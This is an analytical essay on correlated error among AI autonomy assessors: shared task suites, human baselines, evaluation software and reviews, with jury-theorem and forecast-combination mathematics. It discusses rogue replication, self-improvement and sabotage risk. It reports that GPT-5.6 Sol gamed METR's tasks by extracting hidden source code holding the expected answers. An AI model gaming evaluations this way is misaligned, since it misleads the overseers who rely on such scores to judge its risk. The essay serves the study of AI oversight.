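# Shared methods and staff as a source of correlated error in assessments of AI autonomy

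## What do autonomy assessments measure, and what do they agree on?

An autonomy assessment is a published judgement of what an AI system can do over many steps without human help, and of the resulting risk. AI companies publish these assessments, often alongside a new model, as do government institutes and a few independent organisations. The first evaluation listed by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, is from March 2023 and covers GPT-4 and Claude. Developers now tie security measures to autonomy assessments. During 2026, several assessors reached largely the same conclusions about how fast AI systems are gaining autonomy and how far those systems can yet replace the people who build them.

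### Why autonomy counts as a warning sign

An AI agent runs commands, reads the results and picks its own next step, whereas a chatbot answers a question and waits for a person to respond. The longer an agent can work this way, the fewer chances a person has to notice that something is wrong. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) described its autonomy tests as checks on whether AI systems can carry out sequences of actions "in ways that might limit human oversight". In its November 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, METR named two specific dangers: rogue replication, in which a system copies itself and keeps running outside its developer's control, and AI research automation, in which AI systems do some or all of the work of developing further AI systems.

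People worry about research automation because it could accelerate itself. Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes the loop in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* A company hands coding and experiments to its models, the next model arrives sooner and takes over more of the work, and each round leaves less time to check that the new model is safe. The full version of this loop is called recursive self-improvement (RSI). Fortune (2026) reported the fear that it could set off an "intelligence explosion", with AI systems outrunning anyone's ability to control them. When a reporter asked METR staff in spring 2026 how likely such an explosion was to start that year, their answers ranged from under 1% to around 10%, according to a feature carried by The Indian Express.

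On the other side, OpenAI argues in *Research acceleration* (2026) that an automated researcher could also work on safety, and so help solve the problem it creates. But the post also concedes that OpenAI does not yet know how to get safely to full RSI and cannot assume safety work will keep pace.

Autonomy assessments test ability, although the worry is about behaviour. In its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) reasoned that current models' limited capability does more than their alignment (whether a model's aims match its developer's) to reduce the risk of a catastrophic loss of control. A model that cannot carry out long plans cannot carry out long harmful ones. This argument holds only while scores stay low, so it depends on the scores being accurate.

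Developers have written the same idea into their rules. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, has a "Critical" level for AI self-improvement. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic's threshold is the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to fit two years of progress into one, and by then the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to monitor everything that happens inside its AI development. Anthropic revised the threshold in its August *Risk Report* (2026).

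### Who makes the assessments

An assessor is any organization that publishes an autonomy assessment. Among assessors, the developers (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) have the most evidence, because they can test models that nobody outside has used and watch their own staff work with them. They also have the most to lose from an unfavorable result.

Governments set up institutes partly for that reason. The British one is AISI, which called itself the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), successor to the US institute with which AISI began joint testing. In *Early lessons*, AISI argued that outside testers have no conflict of interest, can verify companies' claims, and improve the science by approaching the problem in several ways. This last argument assumes that the testers' approaches differ. AISI also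 judged the science too young for an evaluator to certify any system as safe.

The independent evaluators are small by comparison. METR had about 30 people in spring 2026. Apollo Research, a London organisation, is best known for testing whether models deceive the people who oversee them.

### What they measure with

A task suite is a fixed collection of tasks, with scoring rules, on which evaluators test AI agents. METR's suite consists of software work such as debugging code, setting up servers and training small AI models. The January 2026 version, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, up from 170, and 31 of them would take a skilled person eight hours or more (METR, 2026). In AISI's "narrow cyber suite", a model must find and exploit weaknesses in self-contained computer systems.

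To know how hard a task is, evaluators need a human baseline, which is the measured or estimated time and success of skilled people on the same task. Measuring is expensive. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (AISI, May 2026) reports that the institute timed experts on just over a third of its cyber tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest.

A model only produces text, so evaluators connect it to a scaffold, the software that lets it use tools and act over many steps. The score depends on the scaffold and on how much text the model may read and write. AISI uses a simple scaffold and caps each task at 2.5 million tokens (word fragments), knowing that both choices understate what the best models can do. It keeps the cap because, without it, recent models succeed so often that the institute cannot calculate a result.

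That result is a time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that a model would complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Evaluators estimate it by fitting the model's successes and failures against task length. In AISI's example, Claude Sonnet 4.5, under the token cap, would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, provided that the tasks resemble those in the suite. The 16 minutes doesn't measure how long the model runs. The doubling time is the period in which the best models' horizon doubles.

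A capability index combines many benchmarks into one score per model. The best-known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), published by the research group Epoch AI. Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI, and OpenAI has one too. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that scores on OpenAI's version have risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 points a year on Epoch's since late 2024. Index points have no natural unit, so they are more useful for seeing whether progress is speeding up than for seeing what a model can do.

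### The agreement, stated exactly

Three organizations published similar doubling times within a few months of one another: the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead); AISI, in its May post; and Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself*. The comparable statements on the state of AI research automation come from METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI in *Research acceleration*, and Anthropic in a September post on measuring the pace of AI development.

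| Date (2026) | Assessor | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| *Trend* | | |
| April | AI Futures Project | Time horizons double every 4 to 4.5 months |
| May | AISI | METR's 80% horizon has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024 |
| June | Anthropic | Horizons double "roughly every four months" |
| *Verdict* | | |
| June | METR | GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research |
| September | OpenAI | Agents do well-defined research tasks under human direction; people set the priorities |
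| September | Anthropic | Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision |

The doubling time of "about four months" is rounded, and the estimates vary more than the table suggests. AISI's 4.2 months comes from its own fit to METR's results, and falls to 4 when the fit includes Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from spring 2026. On its own cyber tasks, AISI had estimated 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 in February 2026. Leaving out any single model kept the February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, but Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend. METR's January estimate for the period since 2024 was shorter than any of these, at 89 days. Over a year, horizons grow sixteen-fold if they double every three months, but only about five-fold if they double every five. The assessors clearly agree that progress has become faster than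 the seven-month doubling METR first reported.

Agreement that research is "not fully automated" also needs careful reading, because the phrase would be true of a laboratory where AI did a tenth of the research or nine-tenths of it. By September, OpenAI had announced an automated "research intern" that could handle some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But it also reported that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

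Newer statements don't overturn the verdict, but they weaken the case for it. OpenAI returned to the subject on 18 November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). According to iXBT's summary, its agents now complete 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks on their own, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four- to eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. OpenAI's researchers still credited people with most of the key ideas behind the company's latest models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's AI R&D was moving at about twice its earlier pace, mainly because AI was assisting human researchers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, responded on 5 November that many of the assessment's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up the company's research by an amount that was hard to pin down.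 ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement.

### Scores, trends and verdicts

Two assessors can agree on a model's score, on how fast scores are rising, or on what the scores mean for safety. A shared input causes a different problem in each case.

If every human baseline in a suite is twice as long as it should be, because the people timed did not know the code, every time horizon comes out at double its true value. Any two assessors who use those baselines will then agree on a wrong number. The table shows no agreement of this sort, because no two rows give a time horizon for the same model.

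That mistake would not change the trend. If the true horizon grows as H(t) = H₀ · 2^(t/D), where D is the doubling time, then multiplying it by a constant k changes the starting value H₀ but not D. It also shifts the date at which models appear to reach a given task length by D · log₂ k. If measured horizons are twice the true ones and the doubling time is four months, the estimated date is four months too early. A shared error distorts the doubling time only if it grows or shrinks over the years. For example, an overstatement that increased by 20% in a year would make a true doubling time of 4 months look like 3.7. So assessments that share a constant error can still agree on the correct trend, but a shared error that changes over time, especially one that gets worse as tasks get longer, can lead them to agree on a wrong one.

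A risk verdict also depends on a threshold, an argument from the evidence to the threshold, and often information that only the developer holds. METR still reached a verdict on GPT-5.6 Sol after the measurement meant to support it failed. The model cheated so often, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer, that its 50% horizon depended on how METR counted the cheating. The horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours (with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400) if it was discarded, and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered none of these figures robust. It based its verdict on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared with it, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, so an error in either would directly affect the verdict.

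Assessors can also agree about the level of risk while disagreeing about whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion on automated research. Its objections included the sample size and framing of a staff survey. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold, while Anthropic had said in August that it did not believe they had.

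The remaining agreement has two possible explanations. The assessors may be right that horizons double about every four months and that people are still needed. Or the agreement may come from correlated error, a tendency of several assessors to be wrong in the same direction at the same time. Both explanations can be partly true, for example if the trend is real but the verdict is mistaken. If the assessors are right, people who use other tasks, data and methods should get similar answers, whereas agreement produced by a common fault should weaken as the overlap between assessors shrinks.

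## How much does a second agreeing assessment add if both can be wrong for the same reason?

A second assessment that agrees with the first adds a great deal of evidence if the two assessments' errors are independent, and none if they share every fault. Most pairs of assessors fall somewhere in between, and the mathematics for those cases comes mainly from work on juries, elections and economic forecasts.

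### The jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the original jury theorem in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives its modern form. A group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct, and each member has the same chance of being right, above one half, independently of the others. As the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties), the majority becomes more likely to be right, and this probability approaches certainty. If each member is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time in a group of three, 84% in a group of five and 92% in a group of eleven.

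Independence rarely holds. Voters who never confer can still make the same mistakes because they have seen the same evidence, learned the same concepts or applied the same method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists a shared methodology among these common causes. The resulting correlation is usually positive, because if one voter is wrong, the evidence is more likely to have been misleading, and the others are more likely to be wrong too. In experiments, programmers who wrote software independently also made some of the same mistakes.

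Later writers built dependence into the theorem in several ways. In one model, each voter copies an opinion leader with some probability; if everybody copies, the majority is exactly as accurate as the leader. Ladha's working paper *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech and Correlated Votes* (1991, published as a journal article in 1992) described dependence by the correlation between each pair of votes, and considered how free speech keeps those correlations low. Kaniovski (2008) proved two theorems about juries whose members are all alike. In the first, positive correlation lowers the jury's chance of being right, and adding jurors can lower it further until the jury passes a certain size. The second identifies a family of voting patterns for which correlation doesn't change that chance. The correlation between each pair of voters is therefore not enough to determine how accurate the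 group is.

### Independence given the truth

Two competent assessors will usually agree, and this is not a flaw in their assessments. If a model really can copy itself to a new server and keep running, both should report that it can. *Independent Opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2013) gives the example of a jury. One juror's belief that the defendant is guilty raises the probability that the next juror believes it too, because it raises the probability that the defendant did it. If the jurors' opinions were statistically unrelated, the most likely reason would be that their opinions didn't depend on the facts.

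The jury theorem requires only what Dietrich and Spiekermann call state-conditional independence, which means that once the truth is fixed, one assessor's opinion carries no information about another's. Suppose that an AI model is in fact dangerous and that one assessor has cleared it. If a second assessor is then no more likely to clear it, their errors are independent and their agreement counts in full, but if the second is more likely to clear it, something besides the facts is influencing both assessors in the same direction.

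A high correlation between published judgements proves little about shared error, because some of the agreement comes from experts being right together. *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, by Broomell and Budescu, gives some typical figures. When 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast how many pages of advertising it would sell in a year, the average correlation between any two of them was 0.60. Other studies had found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. Suppose two assessors score a series of AI models and their errors are unrelated. If the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of the models' true abilities is nine times that of each assessor's errors, the two sets of scores will still have a correlation of 0.9.

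A low correlation between two assessors' judgements does not guarantee that they are independent. In Broomell and Budescu's model, unreliable judges correlate less than reliable ones because the noise in their judgements hides what they have in common. Two careless assessors can therefore look more independent than two careful ones. Using different indicators does not guarantee independence either, because the indicators may themselves be correlated. Broomell and Budescu found that this correlation is central to how closely judges agree.

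Assessors often share the same evidence. Dietrich and Spiekermann give the example of a team of doctors using a pregnancy test to judge whether a woman is pregnant. If the test gives a rare false negative, adding more doctors who read the same test doesn't help. They call a problem "hard" when the evidence and circumstances make each person more likely to be wrong than right, and "easy" when they make each person more likely to be right. In the simplest case, where people are right with probability p on easy problems and 1 − p on hard ones, the majority's accuracy approaches the proportion of easy problems as the group grows. If one problem in ten is hard, the majority will be right at most nine times in ten, however large the group.

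Larger groups can do worse than one person. In an invented case, 60% of problems are easy, and each person gets those right 95% of the time. On the other 40%, the evidence is slightly misleading, and each person is right 45% of the time. One person is right 75% of the time overall, but the majority of a very large group is right only 60% of the time, because it is almost certain to be wrong on the hard problems.

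Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that it is reasonable to expect easy problems to outnumber hard ones, because a voter who noticed that she was usually wrong could reverse her opinions and become usually right. This requires voters to find out when they were wrong, and assessors of AI autonomy seldom do. A mistaken clearance comes to light only if the model does harm or if somebody later shows that it could have.

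### The effective number of assessors

For numerical estimates such as doubling times, a short formula gives the loss from dependence. Let n assessors estimate the same quantity. Each estimate is the truth plus an error. The errors average out to zero in the long run, they all have variance σ², and any two of them have correlation r, which is zero or positive. Each error then behaves like the sum of two parts: a part common to everyone, with variance rσ², and a part peculiar to the assessor, with variance (1 − r)σ². Averaging the estimates leaves the common part untouched and divides the variance of the peculiar part by n:

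Var(average) = rσ² + (1 − r)σ²/n = σ² · [1 + (n − 1)r] / n

An average of m fully independent estimates would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of assessors, meaning the number of fully independent assessors that would give as much information as the actual, partly dependent ones:

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

The formula comes from *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985). When r is above zero, the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, because averaging does not remove the error the assessments share.

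| Correlation between errors (r) | 2 assessors | 5 assessors | 20 assessors | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 20 | none |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

When assessors' errors have a correlation of r = 0.5, a second assessor adds a third as much information as an independent one would, and the next three together add only another third. Clemen and Winkler called the upper limits on what correlated experts can add "remarkably low". Morrison and Schmittlein (1991) revisited the result in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* and also described the contribution of an additional correlated expert as usually very small.

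Sharing a method can still be worthwhile if it makes each assessor accurate enough. By the formula, at r = 0.5, five assessors with a common method do as well as five independent ones only if the common method cuts each assessor's error variance by two thirds. A good enough task suite might do that, especially if the alternative is five poor ones. *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods*, a study of people estimating statistical correlations, also reports that averaging over more experts generally improved accuracy much more than averaging over more methods. So a second team that uses the first team's method may still catch a slip in running a test or a strained reading of its results, though it is badly placed to catch a fault in the method.

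### Five clearances and one common flaw

Risk verdicts are closer to a yes or no than to a number, so a worked example is more useful here than an average. The numbers below are invented. Suppose an assessor either clears a model or raises an alarm. The assessor clears a dangerous model 20% of the time and a safe model 90% of the time.

A safe model is then 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 times as likely to be cleared as a dangerous one, so one clearance favours safety by 4.5 to 1. If five assessors err independently, their ratios multiply, and five clearances favour safety by about 1,845 to 1 (4.5⁵).

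Now let half of the 20% come from one flaw common to all five, say a test that cannot detect a certain ability. When a model is dangerous, there is a 10% chance that its danger is of the kind the flaw hides, and then everybody clears it. In the remaining 90% of cases each assessor still misses the danger separately, with a probability of one in nine, which keeps the individual miss rate at 20% (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2). The chance that all five clear a dangerous model is

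0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)⁵ ≈ 0.10002

and the chance that all five clear a safe one is 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. Five clearances now favour safety by only about 5.9 to 1. Each assessor is exactly as good as before, but once one of them has missed a danger, the chance that another misses it has risen from 20% to 56%.

Turning these ratios into probabilities requires a starting estimate. The table assumes a 20% probability, before any assessment, that the model is dangerous.

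| Clearances | Common share of the misses | Odds favouring safety | Probability of danger afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 4.5 to 1 | 5.3% |
| 2 | none | 20 to 1 | 1.2% |
| 2 | half | 7.3 to 1 | 3.3% |
| 5 | none | 1,845 to 1 | 0.014% |
| 5 | a tenth | 29 to 1 | 0.8% |
| 5 | half | 5.9 to 1 | 4.1% |

With the common flaw, five clearances are weaker evidence of safety than two. A dangerous model that has passed two assessments will almost always have done so because of the flaw, and it will pass every later assessment for the same reason. A safe model has a 10% chance of a false alarm at each new assessment, so each further clearance is slightly more likely for a dangerous model hidden by the flaw than for a safe one. This assumes that false alarms occur independently. If they affected all five assessors together, five clearances would favour safety by 9 to 1, and further clearances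 would add practically nothing.

An assessor who doesn't share the flaw adds much more evidence. Suppose four assessors share the flaw and the fifth has the same error rates for unrelated reasons. Five clearances then favour safety by about 29 to 1, five times the ratio when all five share the flaw. The fifth clearance adds more, even though that assessor is no more accurate than the others, because the shared flaw can't have caused it.

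In the example, the effective number also overstates how much agreeing assessments add. When the model is dangerous, the correlation between any two assessors' misses is 0.44. By the averaging formula, five assessors with that correlation are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, but their five clearances carry only as much weight as 1.2 independent clearances. The formula describes the typical error of an average. The danger here is the rare case where every assessor misses at once, and the correlation between pairs is a poor guide to how likely that is.

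### What the model leaves out

Nobody knows the correlation between the errors of AI assessors, and the table shows how strongly it affects the odds. If only a tenth of the misses have a common cause, the odds from five clearances drop from 1,845:1 to 29:1. That tenth corresponds to a correlation of about 0.08 between two assessors' misses. Distinguishing a correlation that small from zero would require roughly 600 models known by other means to be dangerous.

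It is hard to estimate how correlated forecasters' errors are, even in economics, where forecasts can be checked every quarter. In *Combining Economic Forecasts*, Clemen and Winkler (1986) used forecasts of US national product from four leading econometric models over about twelve years. They estimated the correlations between the models' errors from recent results and weighted the forecasts accordingly. Small changes in the estimated correlations caused large changes in the weights. In most of their comparisons, the weighted forecasts were less accurate than a simple average. For nominal growth one quarter ahead, the weighted forecasts had a mean squared error of 25.3, compared with 18.2 for the simple average. A more recent paper, *A Heuristic for Combining Correlated Experts When There Are Few Data*, gives the same explanation for why simple methods perform so well, which is that estimating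 skill and correlation introduces errors of its own.

If assessors are equally accurate and every pair's errors have the same correlation r, the simple average is the best way to combine their answers whatever r is, but a higher r makes that average less reliable. The spread between the answers is a poor guide to how reliable it is, because an error common to all the assessors doesn't affect the spread. On average, the variance among their answers is only 1 − r times each assessor's true error variance. Three estimates of a doubling time may fall within a few days of one another and all be wrong by a month. Without a record from which to estimate r, an observer has to reason from what the assessors visibly have in common and try several values.

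The worked example also covers only missed danger, but shared errors can run in either direction. For instance, human baseline times that are too long inflate time horizons, while AISI's token cap lowers them. The same discount therefore applies when several alarms agree. With the invented error rates, a single alarm favours danger by 8 to 1 and five independent alarms by nearly 33,000 to 1. If half of the false alarms come from one common cause, five alarms favour danger by only about 6.6 to 1. A shared method is a reason to be less confident in the assessors' joint conclusion, but it doesn't show whether the actual danger is higher or lower than they concluded.

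Disagreement can be especially informative when assessors share their methods. Suppose two assessors estimate the same horizon and their errors have a correlation of 0.9. Subtracting one estimate from the other cancels the error they share, so the two estimates should be close. A gap as large as one assessor's typical error (σ) would be unremarkable between independent assessors, but here it is more than twice the usual gap. Its cause is also easier to find, because it must be something the two did differently.

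With yes-or-no verdicts, a lone dissent can be evidence of safety or danger, depending on whether the dissenter shares the other assessors' flaw. In the earlier example of five assessors, four might clear the model while one raises an alarm. If the dissenter shares the flaw, the alarm proves that the flaw was not hiding anything this time, since it would have silenced all five. The four clearances can then be trusted again, and the result favours safety by about 540 to 1, far more than five clearances did. If the dissenter is the outsider, the flaw could still explain the four clearances. The same four-to-one result then slightly favours danger, raising the probability that the model is dangerous from 20% to 23%.

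## Which assessors rely on the same tasks, data and tools?

Several of the best-known estimates of how fast time horizons are growing rely on one task suite, which METR built and runs. Statements about how far AI has automated research draw on more varied sources, including developers' private records. Shared inputs therefore weaken agreement as evidence more for the growth rate than for the extent of research automation.

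### What METR's suite contains

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) combines 170 tasks from three collections. Of these, 97 come from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), whose tasks take a skilled person between one minute and 30 hours. Another 66, called Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), are single steps that take a person 1 to 30 seconds. The last seven are machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench, each rated at eight hours. A program scores every task.

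The SWAA tasks matter little for today's models because Kwa and colleagues wrote them to measure models from before 2023. The horizon of a model that can handle tasks of several hours depends mostly on HCAST and RE-Bench. In the January 2026 revision, METR deleted 15 tasks and added 73 HCAST tasks. HCAST now supplies at least 155 of the 228 tasks, or about two thirds, up from 57%.

The human times also come from METR. For the original suite, its contractors and other skilled testers made more than 800 attempts, lasting 2,529 hours in total, and its researchers estimated the times for 21 HCAST tasks. METR then does two calculations. For each model it fits a curve to the successes and failures:

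p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The 50% horizon is h, because p is one half when t equals h. METR then fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons against the models' release dates, and the slope gives the doubling time.

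Anyone who uses these horizons also relies on METR's choice of tasks. Two tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for an AI system, so a suite with many tasks that are easy for AI raises every model's horizon. Kwa and colleagues described the errors as "highly correlated between models", so they trusted the trend more than any single horizon. But the trend also depends on the tasks. The January revision cut the doubling time for models since 2023 from 165 days to 131, even though it kept most of the old tasks. Horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thought the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty.

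METR has since gone beyond this suite. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published new results for public models on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, such as designing an AI evaluation that METR's researchers would find useful. The doubling times that other assessors published in the spring predate this update.

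### Quoting, re-analysing and rerunning

Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* republishes METR's figures, which Epoch says it takes "directly from METR's own analysis", so the same horizon on both sites is a single measurement. Repeating another assessor's results can also introduce errors. Epoch's introduction describes a model's horizon as the longest task it can complete, whereas METR estimates the task length at which the model would succeed half the time. Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, attributes a four-month doubling time to METR's original plot, which gave seven months.

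System cards, the documents that developers publish with new models, can similarly make one assessment look like two. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release and wrote a summary, which Anthropic reviewed and edited before METR approved the final text. That text appears on METR's website and in Anthropic's system card.

AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months by fitting its own trend to METR's 80% horizons for models from OpenAI's o1-preview onward, whereas METR's January estimate was 89 days (2.9 months). The tasks and human times were largely the same, so they can't explain much of the gap. The success rate probably can't either, because Kwa and colleagues found almost the same doubling time at 50% and at 80%. The remaining explanations are the selection of models and a curve-fitting mistake that METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists as corrected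 in March. Re-analysis by a second assessor can expose problems like these, but any errors in METR's human times would also affect AISI's estimate.

Running the tasks again checks more of the work, including how the model was connected to its tools. For example, *Think Fast* (2026) studies the length of task that models can manage without first writing out their reasoning. It uses METR's human times and the public part of HCAST, which covers 11 of its 78 task families. Where nobody had completed a task, the person who wrote it estimated the time. The new runs are separate evidence about the models, but they can't show whether a "two-hour" task really takes a person two hours.

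Outsiders can re-analyze METR's results more easily than they can rerun its tests, because METR publishes its raw results and analysis code but keeps some tasks private. It also requires companies that host open models for its tests to keep no data from those tests.

### Forecasts and converted scores

The AI Futures Project also builds on METR's results. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes the group as calling METR's suite "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", though he thinks it reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace human workers. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), a METR researcher in turn used a simplified version of the AI Futures Project's model to publish a forecast of when AI will do nearly all AI research. If the two groups' forecasts agree, the shared model and shared data may both be part of the reason.

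Some charts reach the same data by way of a capability index. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, criticises extrapolations that use ECI scores to extend METR's horizons. Whoever draws such a chart must first find models that have both an index score and a METR horizon, and fit a line relating the two:

log₂(horizon) = a + b · (index score)

Suppose the index rises by 14 points a year while METR's horizons double every four months, or three times a year. The fitted line will then add one doubling for every 4.7 points. If the next model scores 14 points higher, the chart will show three doublings, a horizon eight times as long. This apparent confirmation of the four-month trend isn't new evidence, because the line was fitted using that trend. The index does provide separate evidence on whether progress has stayed steady, because its scores come from many other benchmarks,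 but it can't be used to check METR's conversion from scores to hours.

### Shared evaluation software

METR and AISI also share a tool. Until the January revision, METR ran its tests on Vivaria, software it wrote in 2023. It then moved to Inspect, a free framework from AISI that METR describes as widely adopted. Such a framework starts the test environment, passes the model's commands to it and records what happens. It doesn't determine what the tasks are or how long people need for them.

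METR tested how much the change of framework mattered. On the old tasks, two of five models (GPT-4o and o3) scored significantly higher under Vivaria, perhaps because its prompts suited them better. GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes under Vivaria and 6.0 under Inspect. Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimate was lower under Vivaria, at 122 minutes compared with 164 under Inspect, but the margins of error were wide. On the new suite, METR compared three models and found hardly any difference. For example, o3's horizon was 116 minutes under Vivaria and 119 under Inspect. The comparison couldn't reveal a fault that both frameworks share, but it suggests that a fault only in Inspect would have changed the horizons much less than the choice of tasks did.

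More sharing of this sort is likely. AISI published a toolkit for running agents safely in Inspect in August 2025. In May 2026 it agreed to work with the Australian AI Safety Institute on best practices in evaluation, and in June it announced that it would release parts of the research software behind its own evaluations. Shared software makes it easier to repeat another assessor's test exactly, but an undetected bug in it could affect more assessors at once.

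### METR's advice to other assessors

Methods can spread through advice as well as software. In October 2025, METR (2025) reviewed how OpenAI had tested gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download and retrain. OpenAI had retrained it for harmful uses to estimate what a malicious user could achieve. METR made 17 recommendations about the method. OpenAI reported that it had adopted nine, while METR counted eight.

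Some of the changes affected the measurements directly. OpenAI reran all its models on a corrected version of ProtocolQA, a biology benchmark, after finding that the earlier version overstated performance. When METR asked for clear criteria for classing a model as "High" risk, OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but it didn't disclose them. The review covered only biological, chemical and cyber risks, so it can't explain why METR and OpenAI agree about autonomy.

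A second review that month does concern autonomy. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. One of their reasons was that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks lasting more than tens of minutes. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low.

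That agreement shouldn't count as two separate judgements. METR had access to Anthropic's internal evidence, and both documents went through several revisions as the two sides corresponded. An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed three significant and nine minor issues, partly because Anthropic had changed its report in response. METR also used its own time horizons to judge what the models could do. When it questioned Anthropic's claim about complex tasks, it cited HCAST's hour-long tasks as ones Opus 4 might do reliably with very expensive scaffolding. One of Anthropic's two internal reviewers, Daniel Ziegler, also co-authored METR's time-horizon paper.

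METR also used its horizons in later reviews. METR (2026) listed them among the evidence behind its impressions when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. In May, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about automated research despite objecting to the company's evidence. It relied instead on newer evidence, including its own evaluations and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. Although the two relied on different evidence, which normally makes agreement more convincing, their agreement adds little to METR's own findings because METR gave Anthropic's staff survey little weight.

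### Tests and records from outside METR's suite

AISI's narrow cyber suite has its own tasks and human times, and the 4.7-month doubling time AISI found with it in February is close to the 4.2 months from METR's data. Among the trend estimates, this is the best example of different tasks and human times leading to a similar answer. But both measurements use time horizons and test models from the same few developers, and METR's suite includes some cybersecurity tasks. AISI calls software engineering a related but broader skill, so the two doubling times needn't have matched even if both were exactly right.

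Other AISI tests don't use human times. Its two cyber ranges are simulated company networks, and AISI counts how many steps of an attack a model completes. In May it reported that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview had finished one range in six of ten attempts and the other, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. AISI also has RepliBench, a benchmark from April 2025 for the abilities a model would need to copy itself and keep running. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that AISI found fast increases in those abilities. The finding was included in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of research on more than 30 systems.

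Developers have records that nobody else could collect. OpenAI bases its figures on research tasks inside the company, sorted by how long a person would need to do them. Without help, its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, but only 35% in launching them and 25% in writing code for the systems that run finished models. These figures don't depend on HCAST or METR's contractors. Naam uses them, along with data from Google, to argue that charts based on METR's results greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. However, only OpenAI can check its records in full.

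METR, too, has measurements that don't come from its time-horizon suite. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes one based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR compared the cost of the same improvement for people and for AI agents. To find the human cost, it interviewed two leading contributors and had an AI model estimate the work behind past improvements. Both methods gave about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models were cheaper than people only up to budgets of $0 to $3,300, depending on the model. A constrained version of the speedrun was one of the five tasks that METR gave Claude Opus 5.5 in September, alongside a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments. An error in HCAST's human times would not affect results on either task.

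### Tracing each conclusion to its inputs

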